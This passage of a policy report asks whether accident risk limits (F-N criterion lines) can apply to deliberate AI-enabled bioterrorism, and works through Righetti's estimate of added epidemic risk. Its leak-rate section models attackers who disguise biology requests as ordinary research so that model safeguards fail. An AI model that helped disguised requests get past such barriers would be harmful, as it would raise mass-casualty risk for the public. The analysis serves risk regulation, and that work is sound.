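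The last of these has little to do with disasters. If 100 people each face an independent 1% risk, the chance that two or more die is 26%, but the chance that most of them die is practically zero. Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance has the same weakness. In one experiment, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone an equal dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of death, or give it all to half the islanders, leaving that half with a 5% chance and the rest with 15%. Both options had ten expected deaths. All but one chose equal doses. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the total number of deaths slightly more variable, with a standard deviation of 3.0 rather than 2.96. The participants were almost certainly responding to fairness, so their choices show hardly anything about how they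 would regard a disaster.

Wording also affects the answers. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Under one programme, exactly 400 people would die. The other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the question described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, compared with 28% when it described the same results as lives saved.

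These studies all ask about hypothetical choices, and few people have practice making decisions about how many strangers will die. Participants may also have trouble grasping large numbers, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Someone who feels that 1,000 deaths are less than ten times as bad as 100 may not endorse that feeling on reflection. The evidence is therefore a poor reason to give large accidents less weight per death, but it does undermine the claim that regulators must use a steep slope because the public demands one.

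### Why criterion lines give inconsistent verdicts

Another objection applies to criterion lines of any slope. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Evans and Verlander argue that such lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. To apply a line, a regulator divides F(N) by the limit at each N and fails the activity if the largest ratio is above one, ignoring how close the curve comes to the line everywhere else.

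Suppose two sites are judged against the line 0.01/N. The first is a single tank that would kill 1,000 people if it burst, and its burst frequency is 0.000011 a year, or about once in 91,000 years. The limit for 1,000 deaths is once in 100,000 years, so the tank exceeds the limit by 10%. It causes 0.011 expected deaths a year.

The second site is a chemical works that cannot kill more than 1,000 people in one accident. Its F-N curve lies exactly on the line from one death to 1,000, so it passes. The curve is ten times as high as that of the imaginary dam on the line 0.001/N, so the works causes ten times as many expected deaths. This is about 0.075 a year, almost seven times as many as the tank causes.

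Large-event aversion does not justify this verdict. The works also has a thousand-death accident once in 100,000 years, nearly as often as the tank, and it has the smaller accidents too. For the tank to be worse, the exponent α would have to be about 11. At that value, an accident that kills ten people would be as bad as 100 billion accidents that each kill one person.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two activities. In an example from Evans and Høj, one system kills 10 people once in ten years and another kills 100 people once in a century. Each is exactly at its limit, which allows accidents killing N or more people at a frequency of 1/N a year. If a single operator owns both systems, it seems fair to add the two limits, giving 2/N. The combined frequency of accidents that kill 10 or more people is then 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2, and for 100 or more deaths it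 is 0.01 against 0.02. The combined operation uses at most 55% of its limit, although neither system has become safer. If the regulator keeps the limit at 1/N, the same operation exceeds it by 10%. Whether the operator passes depends on where the regulator draws the boundary around the activity and whether the limit grows with it.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, or average harm, instead. The analyst multiplies each accident's frequency by a weight for how bad it is, then adds up the results. If two systems each just meet a limit on this total, together they just meet the combined limit. The American guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for a dam already works this way, with an exponent of one.

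This method still requires choosing an exponent, and Slovic and his colleagues' objection to functions of N applies to it too. Rheinberger and Treich mention another difficulty, raised by the risk analyst Tim Bedford. The calculation needs a probability for each death toll, which analysts estimate from the frequencies of past accidents. These estimates are unreliable for very rare events, so Bedford proposes a formula that also accounts for uncertainty about the probabilities. A regulator could keep the line, which shows what size of accident is the problem, and add a cap on total expected deaths to catch sites like the chemical works.

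### From a thousand deaths to millions

Regulators drew most of these lines for accidents that kill up to about 1,000 people. When the lines are extended to a million deaths, their slope matters far more than their starting height. The table starts with a limit of one in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, which allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from a single hazard, and extends it at three slopes.

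| Slope beyond 1,000 deaths | Limit at 1 million deaths | Expected deaths a year from one hazard at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10 |
| -1 | 1 in 100 million a year | 0.01 |
| -2 | 1 in 100 billion a year | 0.00001 |

For an activity that lies along the whole line, a slope of -1 still lets total expected deaths rise as the line is extended to larger disasters. On the line 0.01/N, each tenfold extension adds 0.023 expected deaths a year, so extending it from 1,000 deaths to a million raises the total from 0.075 to 0.144. With a slope of -2 beyond 1,000 deaths, the same extension adds only about 0.01.

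The flat extension is hard to defend ethically because it allows a thousand times as many expected deaths from the larger event. ANCOLD levelled off its line for dams because engineers could not realistically assure lower frequencies, a reason unrelated to how bad a larger disaster would be.

A slope of -2 needs a strong argument for aversion, because it treats a million-death event as a million times as bad as a thousand-death one, although only a thousand times as many people die. The argument from emergency services cannot support this. Once every hospital is full, more patients cannot reduce spare capacity any further, and N already includes the deaths that result. The loss of trust probably levels off too. A disaster with 1,000 deaths may be enough to shut down an industry, and one with a million deaths can't do much more harm in that way.

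Surveys cannot settle the matter either, because most of them concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. Only one work listed in the review goes beyond 100,000. In it, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems with 200 expected deaths each: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, an even chance that 400 will die, and a certainty that 200 will die. The review classes the evidence as catastrophe acceptance, but Sunstein himself thinks the government should deal with the one-in-a-million risk first. He worries that people neglect such risks because the probability is so low.

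Sunstein's reason is that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote, would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200. This argument from social disruption is the only one that clearly becomes stronger at very high death tolls. Rheinberger and Treich note that an extreme event could destroy the institutions that normally deal with disasters. For example, courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid impact, so victims could not rely on lawsuits for compensation. Human extinction would also prevent all future lives, a loss that N does not include.

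But this argument depends on how much of a society the disaster destroys, and it doesn't imply a steady slope of -2 from 1,000 deaths upwards. COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, and courts and governments continued to function. A million deaths in one small country could stop its courts and government from functioning. The arguments therefore support a slope of -1 as the starting point for extending a line beyond 1,000 deaths, since this gives every death the same weight. They support a steeper slope only for events large enough to threaten a society's survival, and the death toll needed for that will vary from place to place.

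## Can limits for accidents be applied to deliberate misuse of AI?

A regulator could apply an accident limit to the deliberate misuse of AI, but only after making several choices that the limit does not settle. Someone planning an attack can look for a weak barrier, choose among many companies' models, and try to start an epidemic that reaches every country, whereas an accidental dam failure involves no search for weaknesses and threatens only the people downstream. Most of these differences change only the number a developer has to meet, but two are harder to deal with. Past frequencies are a poor guide to an opponent who adapts, and no institution can accept a risk on behalf of the whole world.

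### Attackers who adapt

The NRC's 1986 safety goals leave out sabotage. The agency addresses it through separate security requirements for power plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). The omission is evidence that the risk was hard to estimate, but it does not imply that a nuclear disaster is more tolerable when someone causes it on purpose.

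The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to measure a closely related risk. In 2006 it completed a computer model of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. The model used an event tree, a branching diagram that ran from a group's decision to attack to the resulting deaths. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, including the terrorists' choice of target and agent, as an engineer would estimate the probability that a valve sticks. DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work.

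The Council's 2008 report advised against using the model until DHS had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors, but its deeper objection was to the experts' probabilities for what terrorists would do. Terrorists watch the defences and pick the option that suits them best, so the probability of each choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input. The committee also noted that all the model's assumptions would change after a first attack.

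*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the committee, illustrates the objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. It argues that in a model like the one DHS used, experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the threat look insignificant. Any one combination of target and weapon is unlikely, just as any one wind direction is, but an F-N curve adds the combinations up, which easily fixes part of the problem. Adding them up does not help, however, if the experts have spread the probability evenly over many options and the attacker has settled on the deadliest.

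Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the conventional method of multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, in engineering as much as in terrorism.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied that the attacker's knowledge is what matters. If an attacker reads the defender's ranking and avoids the attacks at the top, the ranking becomes wrong because the attacker has seen it. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

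Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can strike one of two cities. The attack has a 30% chance of success in city A and a 60% chance in city B, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would cut deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would cut them to 200,000 in either. If the attacker knows no more than the defender, he will choose B, and protecting B heavily saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for protecting both lightly. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, he will switch to A the 40% of the time that it would not. Heavy protection of B still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but light protection of both now saves 576,000, so the best defence changes even though the defender's estimates of success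 were correct.

Brown and Cox conclude that F-N curves suit earthquakes and tornadoes but not attackers who reason. Their argument is about how analysts estimate a frequency, whereas a criterion line only specifies how high the frequency may be. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a National Research Council report, the committee objected to using event trees alone but did not reject probabilities. It also criticized DHS for publishing only relative risks, since decision makers need some idea of the actual probabilities and death tolls. A criterion line requires the same information, because a regulator could not compare a ranking with a limit.

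*Hardly Existential* (2010), a conference paper, provides some precedent by comparing the risk of death from terrorism with other hazards that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable. This comparison is easier to make for ordinary terrorism, which has left a record of deaths, than for an AI-enabled epidemic, which has never happened.

Where there is no such record, Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows and preparing for the worst of them. For a risk limit, this means comparing the limit with the top of the plausible range instead of the best guess. The range can be very wide. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with help from a future AI system. Its central estimate is about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to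 13%, so using the top of the range would make the same limit more than ten times harder to meet.

Adaptation also affects the leak rate. Suppose 100 attackers would succeed with an unprotected model. Eighty of them ask openly for help, and 20 disguise their questions as ordinary research. The barriers stop 95% of the open attempts but only 10% of the disguised ones. Suppose also that attackers who switch to disguise do as well as those who began with it.

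| What the 76 blocked open attackers do | Attackers who succeed | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 4 + 18 = 22 | 22% |
| Half try again in disguise | 22 + 34 = 56 | 56% |
| All try again in disguise | 22 + 68 = 90 | 90% |

A developer who tested only open requests would find that 5% got through. Adaptation can also help the defender, because an attacker who expects to be noticed may never try. A leak rate is useful only if testers have had time to look for ways around the barriers, and they may not know where to look. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and notes that most organizations do not systematically list the ways their systems could be misused.

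### One allowance for how many models?

A limit on frequency also needs a unit. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An airline that flies ten million hours a year could therefore have one such failure a century, and an airline that flies ten times as many hours could have one a decade.

The scope of a limit matters in the same way. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The Federal Aviation Administration replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. The change made launches no safer or more dangerous. By the same logic, a limit that covers only biological attacks should be stricter than one that covers every kind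 of mass-casualty misuse.

For AI, the limit could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. Suppose a regulator uses ONR's target of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Suppose also that ten developers each have four models in use, the total risk is the sum of the individual risks, and the allowed risk is divided equally.

| The limit applies to | Allowance for one model | Allowance for one developer | Total for the industry |
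|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Each developer | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole industry | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

When the ten developers share one allowance, each gets a tenth of it. A limit for each model would allow the industry to cause 40 times as much risk, and a developer could increase its own allowance by releasing four specialized models instead of one general one.

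Nuclear and chemical regulators can set a limit for each site because sites far apart mostly endanger different people. A new chemical works in Scotland adds almost nothing to a Londoner's risk. But ten AI models in ten data centres all endanger the same people, and each new model can add to their risk. The closest counterpart to a site limit is therefore a limit for the whole AI industry.

Equal shares are simple, but they shrink whenever another developer enters the market. An eleventh developer would reduce each share from a tenth of the allowance to an eleventh, so the other ten would have to strengthen their safeguards. Dividing the allowance by number of users would avoid this but would match the risk poorly. Attackers prefer models with weak safeguards, so a little-used model could account for most of the danger.

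The limit also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A model that a company withdraws in December could still contribute to an attack two years later. The regulator would have to count such an attack against the year in which the attacker used the model.

### Which world to compare with

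A limit should apply to the AI-attributable risk and not to the total, because some of the risk exists without the AI system. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group at 0.15% without the future AI system and 1.05% with it, before any safeguards. The AI-attributable risk is the difference, 0.9 percentage points.

The risk without AI is already 150 times ONR's target, so every model would fail a limit on total risk, even one that refused to discuss biology. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

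That still leaves open whether the world without the model has no advanced AI, or has competitors' models and the company's own earlier ones. Suppose all ten developers offer equally capable models with no barriers, and together these models add the 0.9 percentage points. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers use another, and the risk stays the same. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. By that test, no single developer caused the added risk, although together they made an epidemic seven times more likely. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could also count models it expects its rivals to release, and then behave recklessly because it assumes that they will.

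The same problem arises when one model follows another. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend assessing how much risk a new model adds compared with existing models and other technology. This is a good way to find out what one release changes, but a limit based on it lets risk accumulate. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points to the risk left by the one before, nine releases can add the full 0.9 without any of them exceeding the limit.

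A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline as a world without any models of this kind, limiting the total risk that the models add together, and dividing that total among them. One way to divide it is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the risk each model adds when it is released over every possible order of release. If the ten models are interchangeable, the first one released adds 0.9 percentage points and the other nine add nothing. Each model comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its share is 0.09 percentage points. If one model were much easier to misuse, its share would be larger.

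A regulator should not give a company a larger allowance because an attacker it turns away can go to a rival. The barriers the company pays for may well save few lives for this reason, but every rival can make the same objection, and if the regulator accepts it from all of them, no company has to install a barrier. Unprotected rivals are a reason to regulate the industry together. A national regulator can do this only for companies within its reach, which is a serious limitation when anyone can download a capable foreign model.

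### Limits for a town and limits for the world

A chemical works endangers thousands of people nearby, but harm from an AI model could occur anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI limit may need to cover the whole world. A limit on individual risk becomes very weak when so many people are exposed. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million per person as broadly acceptable, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, so such an epidemic could occur roughly every 300 years without exceeding HSE's figure.

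It is less obvious whether a societal limit should change with the number of people exposed. One could argue that it should grow, because a larger population also enjoys more of the benefits. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for a dam is 0.001 expected deaths a year. Suppose 100,000 people live below the dam. The world has 80,000 times as many people, so a proportional limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year, or one event that kills a million people every 12,500 years. The unadjusted guideline would allow such an event only once in a billion years. Either way, the calculation applies a guideline for dams to a death toll far larger than it was meant to cover.

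The unadjusted version is closer to what safety regulators do. Reclamation does not relax its guideline when more people live below a dam. If anything, the dam must be less likely to fail, because a failure would kill more people. HSE's point for industrial sites is also the same whatever the size of the neighbouring town.

On the other hand, a country tolerates more risk from all its sites together than from any one of them. If it had 100 sites, each exactly at HSE's limit, it could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about once in 50 years. A regulator who gives the world's entire AI industry the allowance of a single site is therefore being strict. But having more sites mostly means more accidents of the same size, since each site can kill only the people around it, so their combined allowance is a poor argument for tolerating a higher risk of one event that kills millions.

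### Who benefits, and who agreed

HSE regards a risk as tolerable only if it comes with a benefit, and AI may offer very large benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator can allow for greater benefits by setting a less strict limit. Maritime regulators have a formula for this. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would not work well for AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more to society than the revenue of the company that made it possible.

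The risk of misuse should also be weighed only against the benefits that a barrier would take away, such as help for biologists whose legitimate questions resemble an attacker's, rather than the whole value of AI. A hydroelectric dam cannot produce power without holding back the water that makes it dangerous, but a model can help people write software or translate letters without helping anyone produce a virus. The benefits lost to a barrier may be substantial, but they are a small part of what people use AI for.

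Consent is harder to deal with. People who live near a proposed chemical works can object to the plans, and some of them may get jobs there, but someone who has never used an AI model cannot opt out of an epidemic and may live in a country with no influence over the company responsible. HSE's individual limits suggest how much weight a regulator puts on this. The ceiling is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, who have some choice about the risk and gain directly from it, and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. A similar adjustment for AI would be reasonable, though the accident limits don't show how large it should be.

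The burden would also be uneven. An epidemic would probably kill a larger share of the population in countries with few hospitals, while most of the profits from AI would go to other countries. The American standard for oil and gas facilities has stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues. An AI regulator could similarly apply a separate test to the countries least able to respond to an outbreak.

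However, adopting HSE's limit, or a stricter one, would not give a company the public's consent. HSE left such trade-offs to representative institutions, and none represents everyone whom an epidemic would threaten. Meeting the limit would be evidence that the risk is no greater than one British society has tolerated from industry, but not that people elsewhere had agreed to bear it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

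Another objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. A phishing email, for example, tricks someone into opening a harmful link, but its text may look like any other urgent message from a colleague. The harm is in the linked page, which the attacker need not show to the model. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write all emails.

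They make the same point about biological weapons. They argue that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and spreading the agent. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Better training cannot solve this, because the model lacks information about the user's purpose.

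If a filter only partly recognizes dangerous purposes, most of the people it stops will be innocent. Suppose ten million people ask a model about biology, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 100,000 innocent users along with nine or ten attackers.

The objection is strongest when we ask whether a model meets a risk limit. The same model could exceed the limit while companies sell synthetic DNA to anyone, but meet it once they all screen their customers. The developer has changed nothing, so it seems odd to say that the model has become safe.

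Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the existing barriers to an attack is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The future system in Righetti's estimate would coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack, the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor considered hard. This does not weaken their point about context, since a request for help with a failed experiment looks even more innocent than a request for a recipe.

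Their recommendations give developers more to do than the title suggests. They think companies that host models should monitor how people use them, because an account with hundreds of queries is much easier to judge than a single request, and that developers should bear some of the social costs of misuse. This report counts account monitoring as a model-level barrier because the developer runs it around the model, so part of the dispute is about terms. In a 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that some safeguards belong in the wider system but argues that others work best in the model, and that ruling out either is unhelpful.

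Engineers already set limits for parts whose safety depends on the rest of the system. For example, pressure in a chemical tank might rise dangerously once in ten years, and alarms and operators might deal with 99% of these cases before the relief valve has to open. If the limit for a burst tank is one in 100,000 a year, the valve may fail at most once in every 100 times it has to open. If better alarms raise the 99% to 99.9%, the same valve may fail up to once in ten.

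A regulator can derive a leak rate in the same way, by starting with a limit on AI-attributable risk and estimating what downstream controls will stop. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could calculate this rate by studying the model alone, but the developer would still have a definite target. The target would need to change whenever the downstream controls changed.

The remaining question is whether developers should have a share at all. Koessler and colleagues consider the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose makers can neither foresee every use nor answer for it. They reply that the law already handles such cases by requiring more than causation to hold someone responsible. A regulator could, for example, count harm from malicious users but not harm to workers whose jobs AI replaces. Developers could have a share even when an attacker is mainly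 to blame, just as nuclear operators must guard their plants against saboteurs.

Koessler and colleagues think limits on developers are especially justified when a single event can cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. An AI-enabled epidemic meets the first condition and often the second. They would also consider whether someone can intervene effectively at a later stage. For an epidemic, that depends on the downstream controls.

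## How large is the risk before safeguards?

Righetti's central estimate is that, without safeguards, the future AI system he describes would raise the annual probability of a deliberate epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, or about one extra epidemic every 110 years. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic on purpose in this way, so the estimate rests on expert judgement, records of natural epidemics and comparisons with other crimes.

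The estimate covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes larger groups, state weapons programmes and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Righetti therefore considers the result a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems with these abilities. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could raise their chances the most.

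### Six numbers multiplied together

For each of three groups, the calculation starts with a number of people and estimates what share of them would pass each of several hurdles. The last row of the table is the product of the four central values above it.

| Input | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
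| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would seriously try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The three groups together have a 0.77% chance of carrying out an attack each year. The fifth input is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Righetti puts this at 20%, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic 0.15%. The sixth input is the number of deaths, which averages 2.5 million.

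The number of people is one of the better-supported inputs. It comes from American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world.

Laboratory skill is much more disputed. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Persistence also matters a lot. Righetti assumes that half of the remaining attackers give up each time the duration of the work doubles. In his survey for this input, the typical answers implied that 85% of the successes among science graduates would come from people who worked for at least six months. Because most novices would quit before then, an AI system would have to speed up the work a great deal to make a large difference.

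For the third input, he looked at how often people succeed at other difficult crimes. Two of 32 known plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War injured the target, a success rate of 6%. In a study of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded, or 78%. His own values are between these extremes. He set them higher than he would for the general population, because a person who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable and determined. (The summary table in his report labels this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the values are success rates.)

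The evidence is weakest for intent. One way to estimate it is to count past attackers who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one. Righetti counts about two such science graduates in 30 years, or 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Another way is to use the rate at which Americans try to assassinate their president, which is closer to 0.1 per million. Both estimates could be too low if the authorities keep foiled plots secret. For example, public records show about one case involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

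The 20% chance of an epidemic is rounded up from 16%, the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that any suitable known virus could spread widely, a 50% chance that the attacker would identify it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak would then take off. Survey answers on the first judgement fell into two opposing clusters, so the middle value reflects few respondents' opinions.

The death toll estimate is based on natural epidemics. Different methods give averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from disasters that are very unlikely even after an epidemic has begun.

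### What AI changes

Righetti defines the future AI system by two tests. In the first, a randomised trial compares science graduates who have access to the system with others who have only the internet and older AI. The system passes if the share who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months is ten percentage points higher in the group with access. In the second, a panel of national security judges scores attack plans that science graduates wrote with the system's help. The system passes if the plans average 7 out of 9 ("satisfactory"). In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

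He then changes the inputs to match. He doubles the laboratory success rate to 40% for biologists, and raises it to 11% for science graduates and 1% for others. He also doubles the share of the last two groups who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt something that is likely to work. He leaves the share who overcome practical obstacles unchanged. AI would help with planning, but the people who reached this stage would be less exceptional than before, and he assumes these effects roughly cancel.

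| Yearly chance | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a biologist | 0.59% | 1.2% |
| Attack by a science graduate | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| Attack by anyone else | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Any attack | 0.77% | 5.6% |
| Epidemic | 0.15% | 1.1% |

His simulation gives almost the same result, 1.05%. AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the attacks without AI but about a fifth with it, even though their attacks double.

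Nearly half of the added risk depends on the assumption about intent. If AI made people more capable but no more willing, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%. One reviewer of the estimate considered raising the intent numbers but decided this would be too speculative. Increases in capability and intent also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves yearly deaths below 10,000, and raising only their intent to one in a million leaves deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings yearly deaths above 100,000.

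He also considers a system that can help discover a new virus comparable to the one that caused COVID-19. Such a system raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only slightly, to 1.3%, but raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. On an F-N graph, this would mainly stretch the curve to the right.

### Why the report gives 12,000 deaths and not 22,500

The headline result is 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Multiplying the extra 0.9% by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500, almost twice as many.

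The difference comes from how Righetti combines the inputs. He runs 100,000 simulations, each of which draws a value for every input from its plausible range and multiplies them to get yearly deaths. He reports the median result, which is 2,000 deaths without the AI system (90% range 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). Subtracting the first median from the second gives the 12,000.

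Righetti's range for the death toll of an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the values follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is 1 million, but a few very large values raise the average to about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.9% by 2.5 million therefore combines a median frequency with an average death toll.

Expected deaths are an average, so the calculation should use averages throughout, including the simulations in which attacks are unusually frequent. Fitting lognormal distributions to his published results gives these approximate values:

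| Method | Without the AI system | With it | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, as reported | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Median frequency × average death toll | 3,750 | 26,250 | 22,500 |
| Averages throughout | 8,000 | 58,000 | 50,000 |

The figure in the last row depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, because rare combinations of high values contribute so much to it. Even so, a regulator who wants to limit expected deaths should start from a number closer to 50,000 than to 12,000.

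Applying the same lognormal distribution of death tolls to the added 0.9 percentage points gives four points on an F-N curve, which the regulator can compare with a criterion line:

| Deaths (N) | Added yearly frequency of N or more deaths | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 110 years |
| 100,000 | 0.86% | 120 years |
| 1 million | 0.45% | 220 years |
| 10 million | 0.045% | 2,200 years |

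The curve is almost flat up to 100,000 deaths, because an epidemic that takes off will probably kill at least that many people. Beyond that point, the curve falls steeply.

### Other forecasts

Righetti asked six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to work through his calculation using their own values. He chose the experts partly because their published views differed, and asked each participant to spend about five hours. Their typical answers were slightly lower than his, but individuals disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

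The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The table includes the survey's most comparable question, as Righetti reports it.

| Source | Yearly chance without the AI system | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 0.9 points |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 0.5 points |
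| The six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 0.4 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median | about 0.3% | about 2% | about 1.7 points |

The institute's higher figures may partly reflect laboratory accidents, which Righetti leaves out. Righetti and the institute both expect AI to make an epidemic about seven times more likely.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 11 reviewers read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, so his numbers may have influenced theirs. The institute's respondents had not seen his estimates, but he used some of their answers to set his own inputs. The institute also recommended the five superforecasters because they had done well in its survey.

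The reviewers' median estimate of yearly deaths is 2,000 without the AI system and 8,000 with it. For the experts alone, the median rises only from 5,000 to 7,000, although their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic triples. This can happen because each median is calculated separately, so the expert who gave the median chance of an epidemic may not be the one who gave the median number of deaths.

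Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that releasing as open weights (files anyone can download and run) models that can significantly help amateurs would lead to about 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than keeping such models behind good safeguards. This is one researcher's judgement, and it is not limited to lone wolves. It is eight times the reported 12,000 deaths but only twice the 50,000 that comes from using averages, so the disagreement may be smaller than it appears.

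### What tests of AI systems have found

All these forecasts are about an AI system that gives novices substantial help in the laboratory. A randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, found no significant uplift for novices who used models from mid-2025. This is evidence that the 1% estimate does not apply to those models.

However, a trial can easily miss an effect that would matter. Suppose researchers run the trial that Righetti describes, with 100 participants split equally between two groups, and the true success rates are 1% without AI and 11% with it. They should expect at most about one success in the first group and five or six in the second. With numbers this small, a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would find a significant difference only about 35% of the time. The trial would need to be several times larger,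 or other researchers would need to repeat it, before a negative result could rule out a ten-point effect.

A trial with novices also cannot show whether AI helps people who already have training. If AI doubled the success rate of biologists with PhDs and did nothing for anyone else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would still rise from 0.15% to 0.27%.

Models have improved since mid-2025. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise in the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on several biology tests into one number. The tests include working out why an experiment failed and writing code to operate laboratory machines. Some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. The scores of these newer models therefore understate what they could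 do without safeguards.

It is unclear how much more dangerous a model becomes as its test scores improve. SecureBio expects dangerous ability to increase gradually rather than appear at a clear threshold, because a biological attack, unlike a cyberattack, requires physical work. Greenblatt noted that several models available in mid-2025 outperformed expert virologists on a test of practical virology questions, but he put the chance that OpenAI's o3 had crossed the company's own danger threshold at only about 35%.

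The higher scores are a good reason to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, but not to assume that the ten-point threshold has already been crossed, because the mid-2025 models also did well on written tests.

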